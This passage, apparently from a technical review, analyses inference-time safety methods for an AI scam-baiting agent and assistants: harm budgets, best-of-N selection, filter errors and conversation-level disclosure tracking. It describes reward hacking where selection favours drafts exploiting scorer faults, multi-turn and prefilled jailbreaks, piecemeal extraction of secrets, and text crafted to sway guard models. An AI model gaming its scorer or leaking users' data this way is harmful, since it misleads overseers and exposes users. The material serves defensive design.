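Other rows are also inconsistent. A rule that always picks one reply should have a harm rate equal to its share of unsafe choices. At a threshold of 0.5, 284 safe choices imply a rate of 0.355, twice the figure in the table. Picking the safest reply leaves 4 unsafe choices, a rate of 0.009, but the table lists 0.157. The two columns may measure different things, or one of them may be wrong.

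The linear program's figure of 419 safe choices probably counts the highest-probability reply for each request, which could explain the discrepancy. If so, the comparison credits the program with choices made by a different rule from the one its guarantee covers. If the program chose at random according to its probabilities, a harm rate of 0.155 would mean about 68 unsafe choices and 372 safe ones, which is fewer safe choices than the strictest threshold makes.

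The negative cap also departs from the theory, which assumes a budget of zero or more so that the fallback always qualifies. At −2, the average log risk must be at least 2 below the fallback's, which means a typical risk of at most 14% of the fallback's. The fallback itself exceeds this cap, but the program still sends it if no mixture of candidates passes.

At a cap of zero, the strictest that the theory covers, the program's harm rate was 0.397. This is worse than every threshold tested and worse than choosing at random, which would give a rate of about 0.30 because about 30% of the replies in the collection are harmful. Averaging logarithms may be part of the reason, since it lets a few replies with very low scores offset a dangerous one. Llama Guard also missed about 42% of the harmful replies, and no selection rule can identify those from the scores.

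At a cap of −5, the program beats every threshold in the table on both harm and safe choices. But at that cap it makes almost the same choices as the rule that picks the safest reply, with nearly the same refusal quality. The lowest threshold in the table is also 0.1, while Llama Guard's scores on these replies go down to about 0.01. A comparison with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.02 would show whether the program adds anything beyond a threshold.

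Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's wider results are better, though they don't test the cap directly. When each language model scored the candidates itself, Safety Game was best or tied for best in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On SORRY-Bench, it reduced one Llama model's harm rate to 0.051, compared with 0.272 for the best alternative. But for the smallest model, its harm rate of 0.415 was the highest of all the methods, which Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute to poorly calibrated scores.

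On three of the four benchmarks, they replaced the hard cap with a smooth penalty that rises steeply near $T$. They did this because the method usually uses the whole budget under the hard cap, and a tiny change in the scores can then reverse its choice. With their settings, the smooth penalty can never exceed 10, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

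They also tested the program on 100 everyday requests, half of them on mildly sensitive subjects such as medication or investments, to see whether ordinary users would be worse off. It sent the fallback three times where a rule based on helpfulness alone gave a real answer. A 3% rate would be high for an assistant with millions of users, but the sample is too small to estimate the rate reliably.

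### A budget inside a filter

An average cap suits small harms that add up. If the scam-baiter's replies sometimes annoy an innocent person or waste the user's battery, a designer can reasonably accept a certain amount of this per thousand messages. An average cap doesn't suit a harm that is complete after one message, such as sending a user's bank details to a scammer, because keeping other users' details private doesn't help that user.

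Expected-cost limits handle rare, severe harms poorly, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Some research therefore returns to the goal that *Safe RLHF* gave up, a limit that holds for practically every reply. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that holds with probability 1. According to Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, the method treats writing as a series of decisions under a constraint and adds a safety state to the model's internal representation of the text. It therefore needs access to the model's internals, which paid interfaces don't usually provide.

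A filter followed by a budget is simpler and needs only finished drafts. The filter removes any draft that might reveal a real account number or teach the scammer a useful lie. The budget then sets λ for the milder harms among the remaining drafts. The designer should also run the filter during calibration. Otherwise λ will be set partly to penalize drafts the system would never send, and the surviving replies will be duller than necessary.

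Capping expected harm and capping the harm of each reply lead to different choices among the cautious, moderate and bold drafts used earlier to test the linear score. With a cap of 0.2 on expected harm, a linear program picks the coin toss between the cautious and bold drafts. If the same cap applies to every reply, the system sends the moderate draft. This lowers average engagement by a fifth, but it is worthwhile against a scammer who will ask the same question several times, because the system never sends the bold draft.

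For an assistant, the designer needs to take the most care in choosing which prompts to average harm over. A budget calibrated on ordinary traffic keeps the total harm across all users within a known limit, as long as the traffic stays the same. The designer should also calculate the average over hostile prompts alone, and set λ to the higher of the values the two averages require. Protecting against attackers then makes replies somewhat worse for honest users, and the gap between the two values of λ shows roughly how much.

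## Choosing how many candidates to draw

A budget or a filter can only choose among the drafts the model has written. More drafts improve the chance that one is both safe and engaging, but they also make it more likely that a flawed scorer will overrate one. Hossain and colleagues draw five drafts for each scammer message. Researchers studying the same method have drawn as many as 8,192.

### What an extra draft adds

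Suppose that one draft in five is both safe and lively, and that the drafts are independent. The chance that N drafts include at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.8^N$$

If each draft independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67% with five drafts, 89% with ten and 99% with twenty. The fifth draft adds 8 percentage points and the twentieth adds 0.3, because an extra draft helps only when all the earlier ones have failed.

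The winner's average quality levels off in the same way. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best of N drafts beats a single fresh draft at most N/(N+1) of the time, when judged by the score used to select it, because the fresh draft has a 1 in N+1 chance of being the best of the group. The limit is 83% for five drafts and 98% for 64, so the last 59 drafts raise it by only 15 points.

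Drawing more drafts also makes it less likely that the filter rejects them all and the system has to use its fallback. If each draft independently passes with probability 0.5, the chance that five drafts all fail is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

The true figure is higher because the five drafts come from one model and answer the same message. When the scammer demands an account number, most drafts may be harmful, and when the scammer says good morning, hardly any will be. Suppose that 90% of drafts pass on half of the turns and 10% pass on the other half. The average is still 50%, but the chance that all five fail is

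$$\frac{0.1^5 + 0.9^5}{2} \approx 0.30$$

Even twenty drafts would all fail on 6% of turns, whereas with independent drafts this would happen about once in a million turns.

An assistant that draws many candidates can still send harmful answers. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, sent language models harmful requests and wrote the opening words of each answer so that the model seemed to have already agreed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 54% of the requests. Drawing 64 answers and sending the one that a reward model scored highest reduced this to 34%. For those remaining requests, either the model wrote no safe answer or the reward model scored a harmful one highest. If each answer had an independent 54% chance of being harmful, a set of 64 would almost always include a safe one. With a smaller Llama model and a weaker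 reward model, the rate fell only from 68% to 66%, which is within the margin of error.

### Getting drafts that differ

If extra drafts mostly repeat one another, it is better to vary how the model writes them. The easiest way is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often, but the text becomes incoherent at high settings. Another way is to vary the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's Safety Game uses four different ones.

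A scam-baiter could ask for a different tactic in each draft: a question about the scammer's last message, a misunderstanding, an excuse for the delay, or a story about the fictional victim's neighbour. If the scammer demands an account number, the drafts are then less likely to all be unusable, since a story about the neighbour doesn't need to include one.

The designer can check whether the drafts differ enough by recording how often all five fail. If half of all drafts pass but all five fail on 20% of turns, the drafts are still much too alike.

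Lin and Zhang alter the reply while the model is generating it, inserting a word that should raise the reward whenever the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain. This reduced compliance with the harmful requests to 26%, lower than with choosing among 64 ordinary answers. The method requires access to the internals of both the language model and the reward model.

### How far selection moves the output

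Choosing the best of several drafts changes which replies the system sends, even though the model itself stays the same. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which LARA's objective also penalises. For best-of-N it is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The limit is about 0.81 nats for N = 5 and 3.17 for N = 64.

To see where the formula comes from, sort everything the model might write by score, and let $u$ be a reply's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of N drafts has probability density $Nu^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1 as N grows. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

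$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Selection makes a typical sent reply about 2.2 times as likely as it would be with a single draft at 0.81 nats, and about 24 times as likely at 3.17 nats. No reply can become more than N times as likely, because the system can send only what it has drawn. If the model writes a certain disastrous reply once in a million drafts, best-of-5 sends it at most five times in a million.

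Many earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model can write only two replies, each half the time. Even if the system takes so many drafts that it always sends the better reply, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice, which is true of long answers but perhaps not of short ones such as "Hmm, not sure."

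The divergence doesn't show whether the replies have improved. That depends on the scorer.

### Why the winner is overrated

In best-of-N, the reply with the highest score is often the one that the scorer has most overestimated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much.

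Suppose all the drafts for a turn would engage the scammer equally well, with a true E of 0.5, and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top score will average 0.62 among five drafts and 0.73 among 64. The system seems to do better with more drafts, even though all the replies are equally good.

Random errors of this kind waste effort but don't make replies worse. If true quality also varied between drafts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of five drafts would be better than average by about 0.08, and the highest-scoring of 64 by about 0.17. Both gains would be half as large as the difference in scores.

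Quality falls only if the replies with the very highest scores are worse than those just below them. Suppose that true quality equals the score's percentile $u$, except that the top 5% of replies are worthless because they exploit a fault in the scorer. The winner's average true quality is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\times 0.95^{\,N+1}$$

| Drafts | Winner's average percentile by score | Winner's average true quality |
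|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Four drafts are best here, and 64 are far worse than one. If only 1% of replies exploited the fault, the best number would be nine or ten. The best number grows only with the square root of the scorer's reliability among the highest-scoring replies, so making such exploits a hundred times rarer would justify about ten times as many drafts.

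The scam-baiter may well have a fault of this kind, because replies that leak information tend to get high engagement scores.

### When more drafts make the reply worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others to imitate it. When they selected replies with an imitation, the original model's scores for those replies first rose with N and then fell.

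Khalaf and colleagues prove that as the number of candidates N grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. This is weaker than their description of the rise and fall as inevitable, because quality may never fall if the scorer is good enough and falls from the start if it is bad enough.

Selecting from many candidates can make answers more or less accurate, depending on the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drew 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems from a small language model. With the weakest of four reward models, the selected answers were 5.6% less accurate than the model's ordinary answers. With the two largest, they were 12% and 13% more accurate.

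The decline can also start early. Lin and Zhang used a strong reward model to choose among 2 to 48 drafts on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy peaked and then declined within that range, while the reward kept rising. Even after the decline, accuracy can still be higher than with a single answer. In their main test on the same benchmark, best-of-64 scored 52.5%, compared with 44.1% for single answers.

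These tests use questions with known answers. A scam-baiter's engagement score has no answer key, so its designer might not notice the decline.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose N by measurement. The designer collects a sample of drafts with both the system's scores and trustworthy human ratings, and sorts them by score. Averaging the ratings with weights $Nu^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of drafts with lower scores, estimates the expected quality of best-of-N for any N, without generating new drafts. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds the best N this way. For large N, however, the estimate depends on very few drafts. At N = 64, about 11 of every 1,000 drafts, those with the highest scores, carry half of the weight.

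**Softer selection** picks draft $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$, so it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring draft. The choice is random when β is zero and becomes ordinary best-of-N when β is very large. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between score and true quality for the top 5% of 60,000 replies. With about 50 or more drafts, softer selection with the best β achieved roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

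**Pessimistic scores** subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary replies. The network predicts badly when a reply is unlike those it trained on, and the size of its error becomes the penalty:

$$\text{score} = r - \lambda \times (\text{prediction error})^2$$

The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. The small network was trained only on problems like those in the first row.

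| Test | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

In the second row, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most ordinary answer, which is good evidence that unusual replies cause much of the trouble. This is less reassuring for a scam-baiter, because "My son lives in New York" is an ordinary thing to write, and a penalty for unusual replies wouldn't affect it.

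Huang and colleagues apply pessimism to the choice among replies instead. Their method limits how much selection can multiply the probability of any reply. This limit stays fixed as N grows, whereas best-of-N can multiply a reply's probability by up to N. With the weakest reward model, their method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is too small to distinguish from no change. With the two strongest, it did about as well as best-of-N.

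An ensemble scores each draft with several models and accepts a high score only if the models agree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because models trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes. The scam-baiter's guard model may grade its own drafts, so adding a second scorer from a different developer is probably the easiest improvement.

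### What gets past the filter

A safety filter doesn't remove the problem, because its mistakes also accumulate as the pool grows. Suppose that 10% of drafts are harmful and the filter misses 5% of those. One draft in 200 is then harmful and undetected. If the drafts are independent, the chance that the pool contains at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.995^N$$

This is 2.5% for five drafts and 27% for 64.

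How often the system sends an undetected harmful draft depends on the ranking. If the ranking treats these drafts like any others, the system sends one on about 0.6% of turns, regardless of how many drafts it generates. If the ranking always puts them first, the system sends one whenever the pool contains one. Over 20 turns, the chance of sending at least one is about 10% in the first case. In the second, it is 39% with five drafts per turn and nearly 100% with 64.

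The scam-baiter is probably closer to the second case. A leak passes the filter only because its harm score is too low, so the penalty for harm can't offset its high engagement score. To draw 64 drafts with no more risk than five, the designer would need a filter that misses about 0.4% of harmful drafts instead of 5%.

The best test of this effect comes from robotics. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot model propose several movements and used a deliberately inaccurate simulator to predict the result of each. Their rule discarded every movement that the simulator predicted would be unsafe, then chose the remaining one that made the most progress on the task. The rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times when it was given the first five proposals, and 161 times when it was given all 75 for the same situations.

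The increase is much smaller than it would have been if the rule had always preferred unsafe movements and the proposals had been independent. When the rule weighed safety against progress instead of filtering, going from 1 proposal to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1% over all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5%. But violations rose in some cases, such as one group of tasks near people, where they went from 10% to 18% between 30 and 75 proposals.

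Softer selection helped here too, reducing violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error. Khattar and colleagues also tried fitting new weights for safety and progress, which improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

A designer who changes N, the number of drafts, should recalibrate the filter. The conformal method counts a turn as a failure if any harmful draft passes, so a threshold that meets a 1% failure limit with five drafts may not meet it with ten.

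### Cost and delay

Each extra draft takes computation to generate and score. In Lin and Zhang's timings, best-of-64 took 200.7 minutes to produce 100 replies of at most 150 tokens, or about two minutes per reply. If time scaled in proportion to the number of drafts, five drafts would take about nine seconds. This is a rough estimate, because a powerful processor can generate several drafts at once. A phone has less memory and may have to generate them one at a time.

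Some delay is harmless in scam-baiting. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs over 20 seconds for a 15-word message, so an instant answer would look suspicious, and an email can wait for hours. Drawing more candidates still uses more battery and computing time, which adds up over a long conversation.

The system can avoid much of this computation by writing one draft at a time and sending the first that passes the filter and is engaging enough. If one draft in five meets both conditions and the system can write up to five, it will write 3.4 on average. This also limits over-optimisation, because the system no longer searches for the highest score. With the error rates above, and assuming that every harmful draft the filter misses is engaging enough, the system would send a harmful reply on at most 2.4% of turns, even with a limit of 64 drafts.

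Lin and Zhang's results suggest that such a rule might make a system less safe under attack. They also tested rejection sampling, which draws replies until it accepts one. On ordinary requests, it took half as long as best-of-64, and another language model rated its replies almost as helpful, at 8.57 on average compared with 8.67. Under attack, it complied with 47% of harmful requests, compared with 34% for best-of-64.

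For a scam-baiter, about five varied drafts with early stopping seems a sensible start, and the designer should draw more only if human raters find that doing so improves the replies sent. Extra drafts can also help when the filter often rejects all five, but changing tactic will probably help more than another ten attempts at the same answer.

Best-of-N suits an assistant less well, although it had the best results among the methods *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* tested that don't retrain the model. Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, but with best-of-N the system can't show the first word until it has finished and compared every draft. An assistant could instead write one answer for most requests and draw several only when a quick first check flags the request as suspicious, so honest users would rarely have to wait.

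## Keeping control over a whole conversation

The system drafts, filters and ranks candidates for each message, and repeats this every time the scammer replies, perhaps fifty times. If it judges each turn separately, the scammer can piece together a secret from replies that all passed the filter, and a small chance of error per turn becomes a large chance of error over the whole conversation.

### How small leaks and rare errors add up

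Suppose that revealing an account number in one message has a harm score of 1. The filter blocks that message, and with γ = 1 the scam-baiter's squared penalty would be 1.0. If the system instead reveals the number in five parts, each with a harm score of 0.2, every part passes the limit of 0.4 and the penalties add up to only 0.2. For a secret in $n$ equal parts, the total penalty is

$$n\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

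so a more patient scammer incurs a lower penalty. Three parts are enough to get past the filter, at 0.33 each. A linear penalty would charge as much for the parts as for the whole, but the filter would still miss them.

Sample replies from Hossain and colleagues show how this could happen. In one, the AI says it was born in July, in Chicago. In another, it mentions the son in New York. Hossain and colleagues rate both as medium harm, but together they would help a scammer who wanted to ring the son and pose as his parent's bank. The prompt for the PII risk score instructs the model to evaluate only the agent's response and does not direct it to count what earlier replies revealed.

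Errors accumulate too. If a filter misses a harmful reply in 1% of turns, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 50 turns is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

To keep that chance below 1%, the filter could fail on at most about one turn in 5,000. The longest conversation in Hossain and colleagues' scam-baiting data has 871 messages. If the baiter wrote half of them, a filter with a 1% miss rate would almost certainly have failed at least once.

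The filter's errors within a conversation are probably related, which can lower the chance that a conversation contains at least one. If the filter failed on every turn of 1% of conversations and never in the others, that chance would stay at 1% however long the conversations were. But a hostile counterpart can raise it by steering towards subjects that the filter handles badly.

Measured risk also grows as conversations get longer. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied language-model agents that pass messages to each other while working on a task. Cumulative disclosure rose from 0.020 after one turn to 0.321 after twenty. A constant, independent 2% chance per turn would give a similar total, 0.33, but most of the increase came early, so the risk per turn wasn't constant. *SafeMT* (2025) tested 17 models that handle both images and text, and found that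 attacks succeeded more often as harmful dialogues got longer.

### Scoring the transcript

The most direct remedy is to add each draft to the transcript and score the whole text. The scorer then evaluates the birth month, the city and the son together.

This causes trouble when the transcript is already harmful. If the user sent part of an account number before the AI took over, the transcript might score 0.5 before the AI has written anything. Even "Hmm, not sure" would then fail a limit of 0.4. The filter should therefore look at the increase that draft $g$ causes:

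$$\Delta H(g) = H(\text{transcript}+g) - H(\text{transcript})$$

Limiting only the size of each increase would bring back the original problem, because five increases of 0.2 would all pass. The system also needs to limit their total.

Research on other systems supports judging the accumulated text. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges only across several requests. It recommends that providers keep the requests in order and evaluate them together before generating each new image. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) studies dialogues that become dangerous only after several turns, and similarly concludes that a model needs a persistent estimate of risk, updated as the user's intentions become clearer.

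### Guards for long conversations

A guard built for single messages may not be good at keeping control over a whole conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that converts each turn into a compact numerical representation. A small second component examines the sequence of these representations and returns to the detail of a turn when necessary, so a large model doesn't have to process the whole transcript. The detector reached an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations. The best alternative, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-positive rate.

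Hu and colleagues work for Zscaler, a security company, and a specialised detector presumably has an advantage over a general-purpose model. A filter must also flag a harmful reply before it is sent, and an F1 score for whole conversations doesn't measure whether it does.

*THRD* (2026) describes a defence that requires no training. One component checks the conversation history for role play, a drift towards sensitive topics, and earlier turns that form steps towards a harmful goal. Another checks the finished reply, because models recognise harmful content more reliably than they avoid writing it. The defence treats a partly helpful answer as a sign that the conversation is moving towards harm, even if it breaks no rule.

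*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the assistant itself to assess the user's intent and state a safety decision in a fixed format before writing its reply. Because the decision is separate text, a simple rule can reward the model when it matches the known type of the training conversation. Across two model families and fourteen benchmarks, this training gave the best multi-turn safety in the comparison but modestly reduced helpfulness.

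More context can also make a detector worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) examines a detector that compares a prompt's gradient, the adjustment that training on the prompt would make to a model, with the gradients of known unsafe prompts. For a conversation, the detector scores short windows of user messages and keeps the highest score. It ranked a jailbreak above a synthetic harmless conversation 98% of the time. When the harmless conversations were realistic, it worked best with windows of a single message.

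Keeping the highest score also creates more false alarms in long conversations. If each harmless window has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 39% of harmless conversations with 50 windows will trigger an alarm. The paper recommends a threshold that depends on conversation length, which would correct for this.

The gradient detector was originally designed for single prompts, whereas Hu and colleagues designed theirs for conversations. This may explain why context helped their detector but hurt the gradient detector. A designer could run a short-window check alongside a conversation-level guard and calibrate both on real harmless conversations of similar length.

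### A record of facts and a disclosure budget

A written record of which facts about the user have been revealed is probably more dependable than repeated judgements by a guard. After each turn, the system notes which real facts the counterpart now has, including any that the user revealed before the AI took over. It then penalizes each draft only for revealing real facts that the counterpart doesn't already have.

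Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, use such a budget to protect private files from a cloud-based model that plans work on them. A program on the user's own machine describes each file to the planner in coarse categories and keeps a running total of what it has disclosed:

$$B(o) = \sum_t \ \sum_{f\ \text{new at}\ t} w_f$$

Here $o$ is the file or other object, $f$ is a field of its description, and $w_f$ is that field's weight. A rough indication of age has a weight of 0.5, and a link to another object has a weight of 3. The program blocks any release that would take the total over the object's limit. Some steps also need a person's approval.

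The next table applies this to a scam-baiter with a budget of 0.4 and invented weights.

| Turn | Real fact in the draft | Charge | Total if sent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home town | 0.2 | 0.2 | Send |
| 2 | Home town again | 0 | 0.2 | Send |
| 3 | Birth month | 0.2 | 0.4 | Send |
| 4 | Employer | 0.2 | 0.6 | Reject |

The same budget would stop disclosure of the five-part secret after two parts. Two parts of an account number may already be too many, so account numbers should have their own budget of zero.

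A simple total doesn't capture how facts combine. In a town of 60,000 people, knowing someone's birth month narrows the search to about 5,000 people, but knowing their full date of birth narrows it to two or three. Yu and colleagues suggest stronger versions of the budget that would measure the loss of uncertainty or track how many possibilities remain. Their own version is a practical rule, with no formal guarantee about how much an observer can infer.

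In tests on 60 tasks, PlanTwin sent none of the sensitive items to the planner, whereas redacting each request separately leaked 16.5% of them. This result supports the coarse descriptions more than the budget, because the redactor leaked items it failed to recognise, such as passwords written into code. A record has the same weakness, since it can't count a fact the detector misses. When Ogundoyin and Ikram tested their own filter for messages between agents, the detector had missed 95.5% of the remaining disclosures.

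The component that writes the drafts shouldn't see the list of real facts. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) finds that users reveal more when an assistant with a long-term memory mentions something it has stored. In later turns, users disclosed specific personal facts in 18.5% of their messages to an assistant with memory, compared with 12.1% without. That study concerns users confiding in an assistant, but a scam-baiter that reads "lives in Chicago" before writing may well mention Chicago. The writer needs only the fictional victim's details and a note of which ones it has already used, to keep its story consistent.

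Each user should have one budget across all their conversations. Otherwise a scammer could get a fresh budget by writing from a new number, and two scammers who share what they learn could get twice the budget.

### Planning beyond the next reply

Under a budget, the best reply for this turn may be a poor choice for the conversation. Suppose ten turns remain and the budget is 0.4. A bold reply has E = 0.9 and uses 0.2, a careful reply has E = 0.6 and uses 0.02, and a stalling line has E = 0.3 and uses nothing. A system that always sends the most engaging reply that fits the remaining budget will send two bold replies and then eight stalling lines, for a total engagement of 4.2. Ten careful replies would total 6.0 and use only half the budget.

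The mathematical framework for such problems is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action in its current state, incurs a cost, and moves to a new state. It aims for the best overall result while keeping the total cost within a limit. Ji and colleagues base their guarantee for single replies on this framework, with the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

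Their method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining safety budget $z$ to the state. It starts at the full budget $d$ and changes after each token:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

where $c_t$ is the safety cost of the token and γ is a discount factor, unrelated to the weight in the scam-baiter's formula. If $z$ falls to zero or below, the reply receives an infinite penalty. Any policy with a finite expected penalty must therefore stay within the budget with probability 1.

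InferenceGuard writes several continuations a block of tokens at a time and keeps the most promising. A small network called a critic predicts whether each continuation will finish within the budget and how good the finished reply will be. If every continuation fails, the next attempt can't use the same tokens in the same positions.

On a set of safety test prompts, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of replies within budget for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B. About one Alpaca-7B reply in eleven therefore exceeded the budget despite the theorem's guarantee, which covers the optimal policy. A search with a learned critic only approximates that policy. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

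InferenceGuard's budget also resets with every reply. A designer could extend it to a whole conversation by treating each message as one action. The discount factor should then be 1, because with a factor of 0.95 a leak on turn 20 would count for only about a third as much as one at the start. The system would also have to handle uncertainty about the next state, since nobody knows what a scammer will write next, whereas the text is known exactly after a model adds a token. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh restrict their Safety Game to a single exchange partly because the best safe behaviour is much harder to work out over many turns.

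The system can stay within its budget without predicting what the scammer will do, because it knows how much of the budget each draft is estimated to use before sending it and can always stay silent. Predictions matter only for using the budget well, and a modest approach may be enough for that, such as favouring drafts that give the fictional victim an excuse for the next few turns.

### How the scam-baiter scores a conversation

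Hossain and colleagues don't keep a disclosure budget. Their conversation-level control is mainly a running estimate of whether the other person is a scammer. Each message from that person gets a scam score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the system combines these in one of two ways. The first is a plain sum. The second is a moving average meant to give more weight to recent messages:

$$e_1 = s_1, \qquad e_t = \phi s_t + (1-\phi)e_{t-1}, \qquad \phi = \frac{2}{T+1}$$

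where $T$ is the number of messages. The system then adds a separate score for the whole conversation, which takes both sides into account. If the total exceeds θ1, it flags the conversation and, with the user's consent, activates the AI.

The plain sum of message scores grows with the length of the conversation, so anyone who chats for long enough will eventually count as a scammer. If harmless messages score 0.05 each, the sum exceeds 0.7, the threshold θ1 that Hossain and colleagues use, at the fifteenth message.

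The moving average avoids this, but its weights don't work as Hossain and colleagues intend. With 30 messages, φ is 2/31, so the latest message has a weight of only 0.06. The first has a weight of 0.14, because the average starts from that message and φ is too small for the message's influence to fade. A fixed φ of 0.2 would give the latest message a weight of 0.2 and the first almost none.

The table compares these rules, and the highest single score, for three conversations of 30 messages.

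| Message scores | Sum | Average, φ = 2/31 | Average, φ = 0.2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 29 at 0.05, then one at 1 | 2.45 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 25 at 0.05, then five at 0.9 | 5.75 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

After five blatant demands in a row, the scam-baiter's average is only 0.29, so activation depends mostly on the whole-conversation score. The average with φ = 0.2 responds much faster. The highest score responds immediately, but a single mistake is enough to trigger it.

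The second threshold, θ2, is for reviewing whether to continue. A total below θ2 or above θ1 brings up the prompt to terminate, continue or report. This gives an innocent person a way out, since their messages should lower the score over time. With a plain sum, however, no later message can bring the total back below 0.7 once it has passed that level, so a grandchild mistaken for a scammer would still be classified as one.

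Both thresholds are 0.7, and setting them apart would spare the user constant prompts. For example, the AI could take over when a recency-weighted score rises above 0.7 and ask the user to review that decision only if the score falls below 0.4. The AI should also interrupt the user if the scammer makes threats or seems to know where the user lives, but not just because the score is high, which is normal when talking to a scammer. Each prompt should include a short list of what the scammer has learned, and the AI should stop if the user doesn't answer.

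### A counterpart who adapts

All these scores and thresholds come from past conversations, but a live counterpart can change tactics in response to the system. Hossain and colleagues tested the AI on scammers' messages from existing conversations, so the scammers couldn't react to its replies. Hossain and colleagues list simulating adaptive adversaries as future work.

A scammer who notices the stalling may leave, which reduces engagement but does not harm the user. A scammer who stays and starts testing the system is more dangerous. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that agents disclosed information in 25.9% of turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% of turns with other kinds of question. If the turns were independent, four such questions would lead to at least one disclosure 70% of the time.

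Confirmations are also hard for a filter to catch. "Yes, that's right" contains no personal details, so a search for PII will pass it. The system can combine the question and the answer into one statement, such as "the user banks at this branch", and check that statement against the record. It should also respond the same way to right and wrong guesses, because a change of manner can confirm a fact as clearly as a yes.

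The counterpart may also write text meant to mislead the scorer. Some guards are vulnerable because the prompt sways their judgement of the reply, an effect Lek and colleagues measured. PlanTwin limits the equivalent risk by never showing raw files to the cloud-based planner, so instructions hidden in a file can't reach it directly. Hidden text could still cause the local program to mislabel a file, so Yu and colleagues add fixed-rule checks and send uncertain cases for review.

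A scam-baiter can use the same separation. One component could summarise what the scammer is asking for, and the harm scorer would see only the summary and the draft. The summary might be wrong, so the most important check should not use a language model. A program can compare each draft with the user's real account number without processing the scammer's message, so the scammer's wording cannot change how the check works.

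*SafeMT* tests another defence for assistants, a moderator that looks for malicious intent hidden in the dialogue and gives the model the relevant safety policies. On several open models, the moderator reduced successful multi-turn attacks more than existing guard models did. *THRD* and *ShallowDefend* also target attacks spread over several turns. An attacker who studies the defence first is harder to resist than a known set of attacks.

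The system can at least watch for signs of pressure. If the filter normally rejects one draft in five but has rejected 14 of the last 15, the system should tighten its limits or stop, even if one draft passes.

### When to stop

A limit on the number of turns is the simplest protection against accumulated error. If each turn has an independent probability $q$ of a serious leak, and the designer accepts a probability ε over the whole conversation, the greatest number of turns is

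$$T_{\max} = \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With ε at 1%, the limit is ten turns if $q$ is 0.1% and a hundred if $q$ is 0.01%. Ten turns may be enough to be useful, since half of the mule accounts in Siadati and colleagues' data were disclosed within eight.

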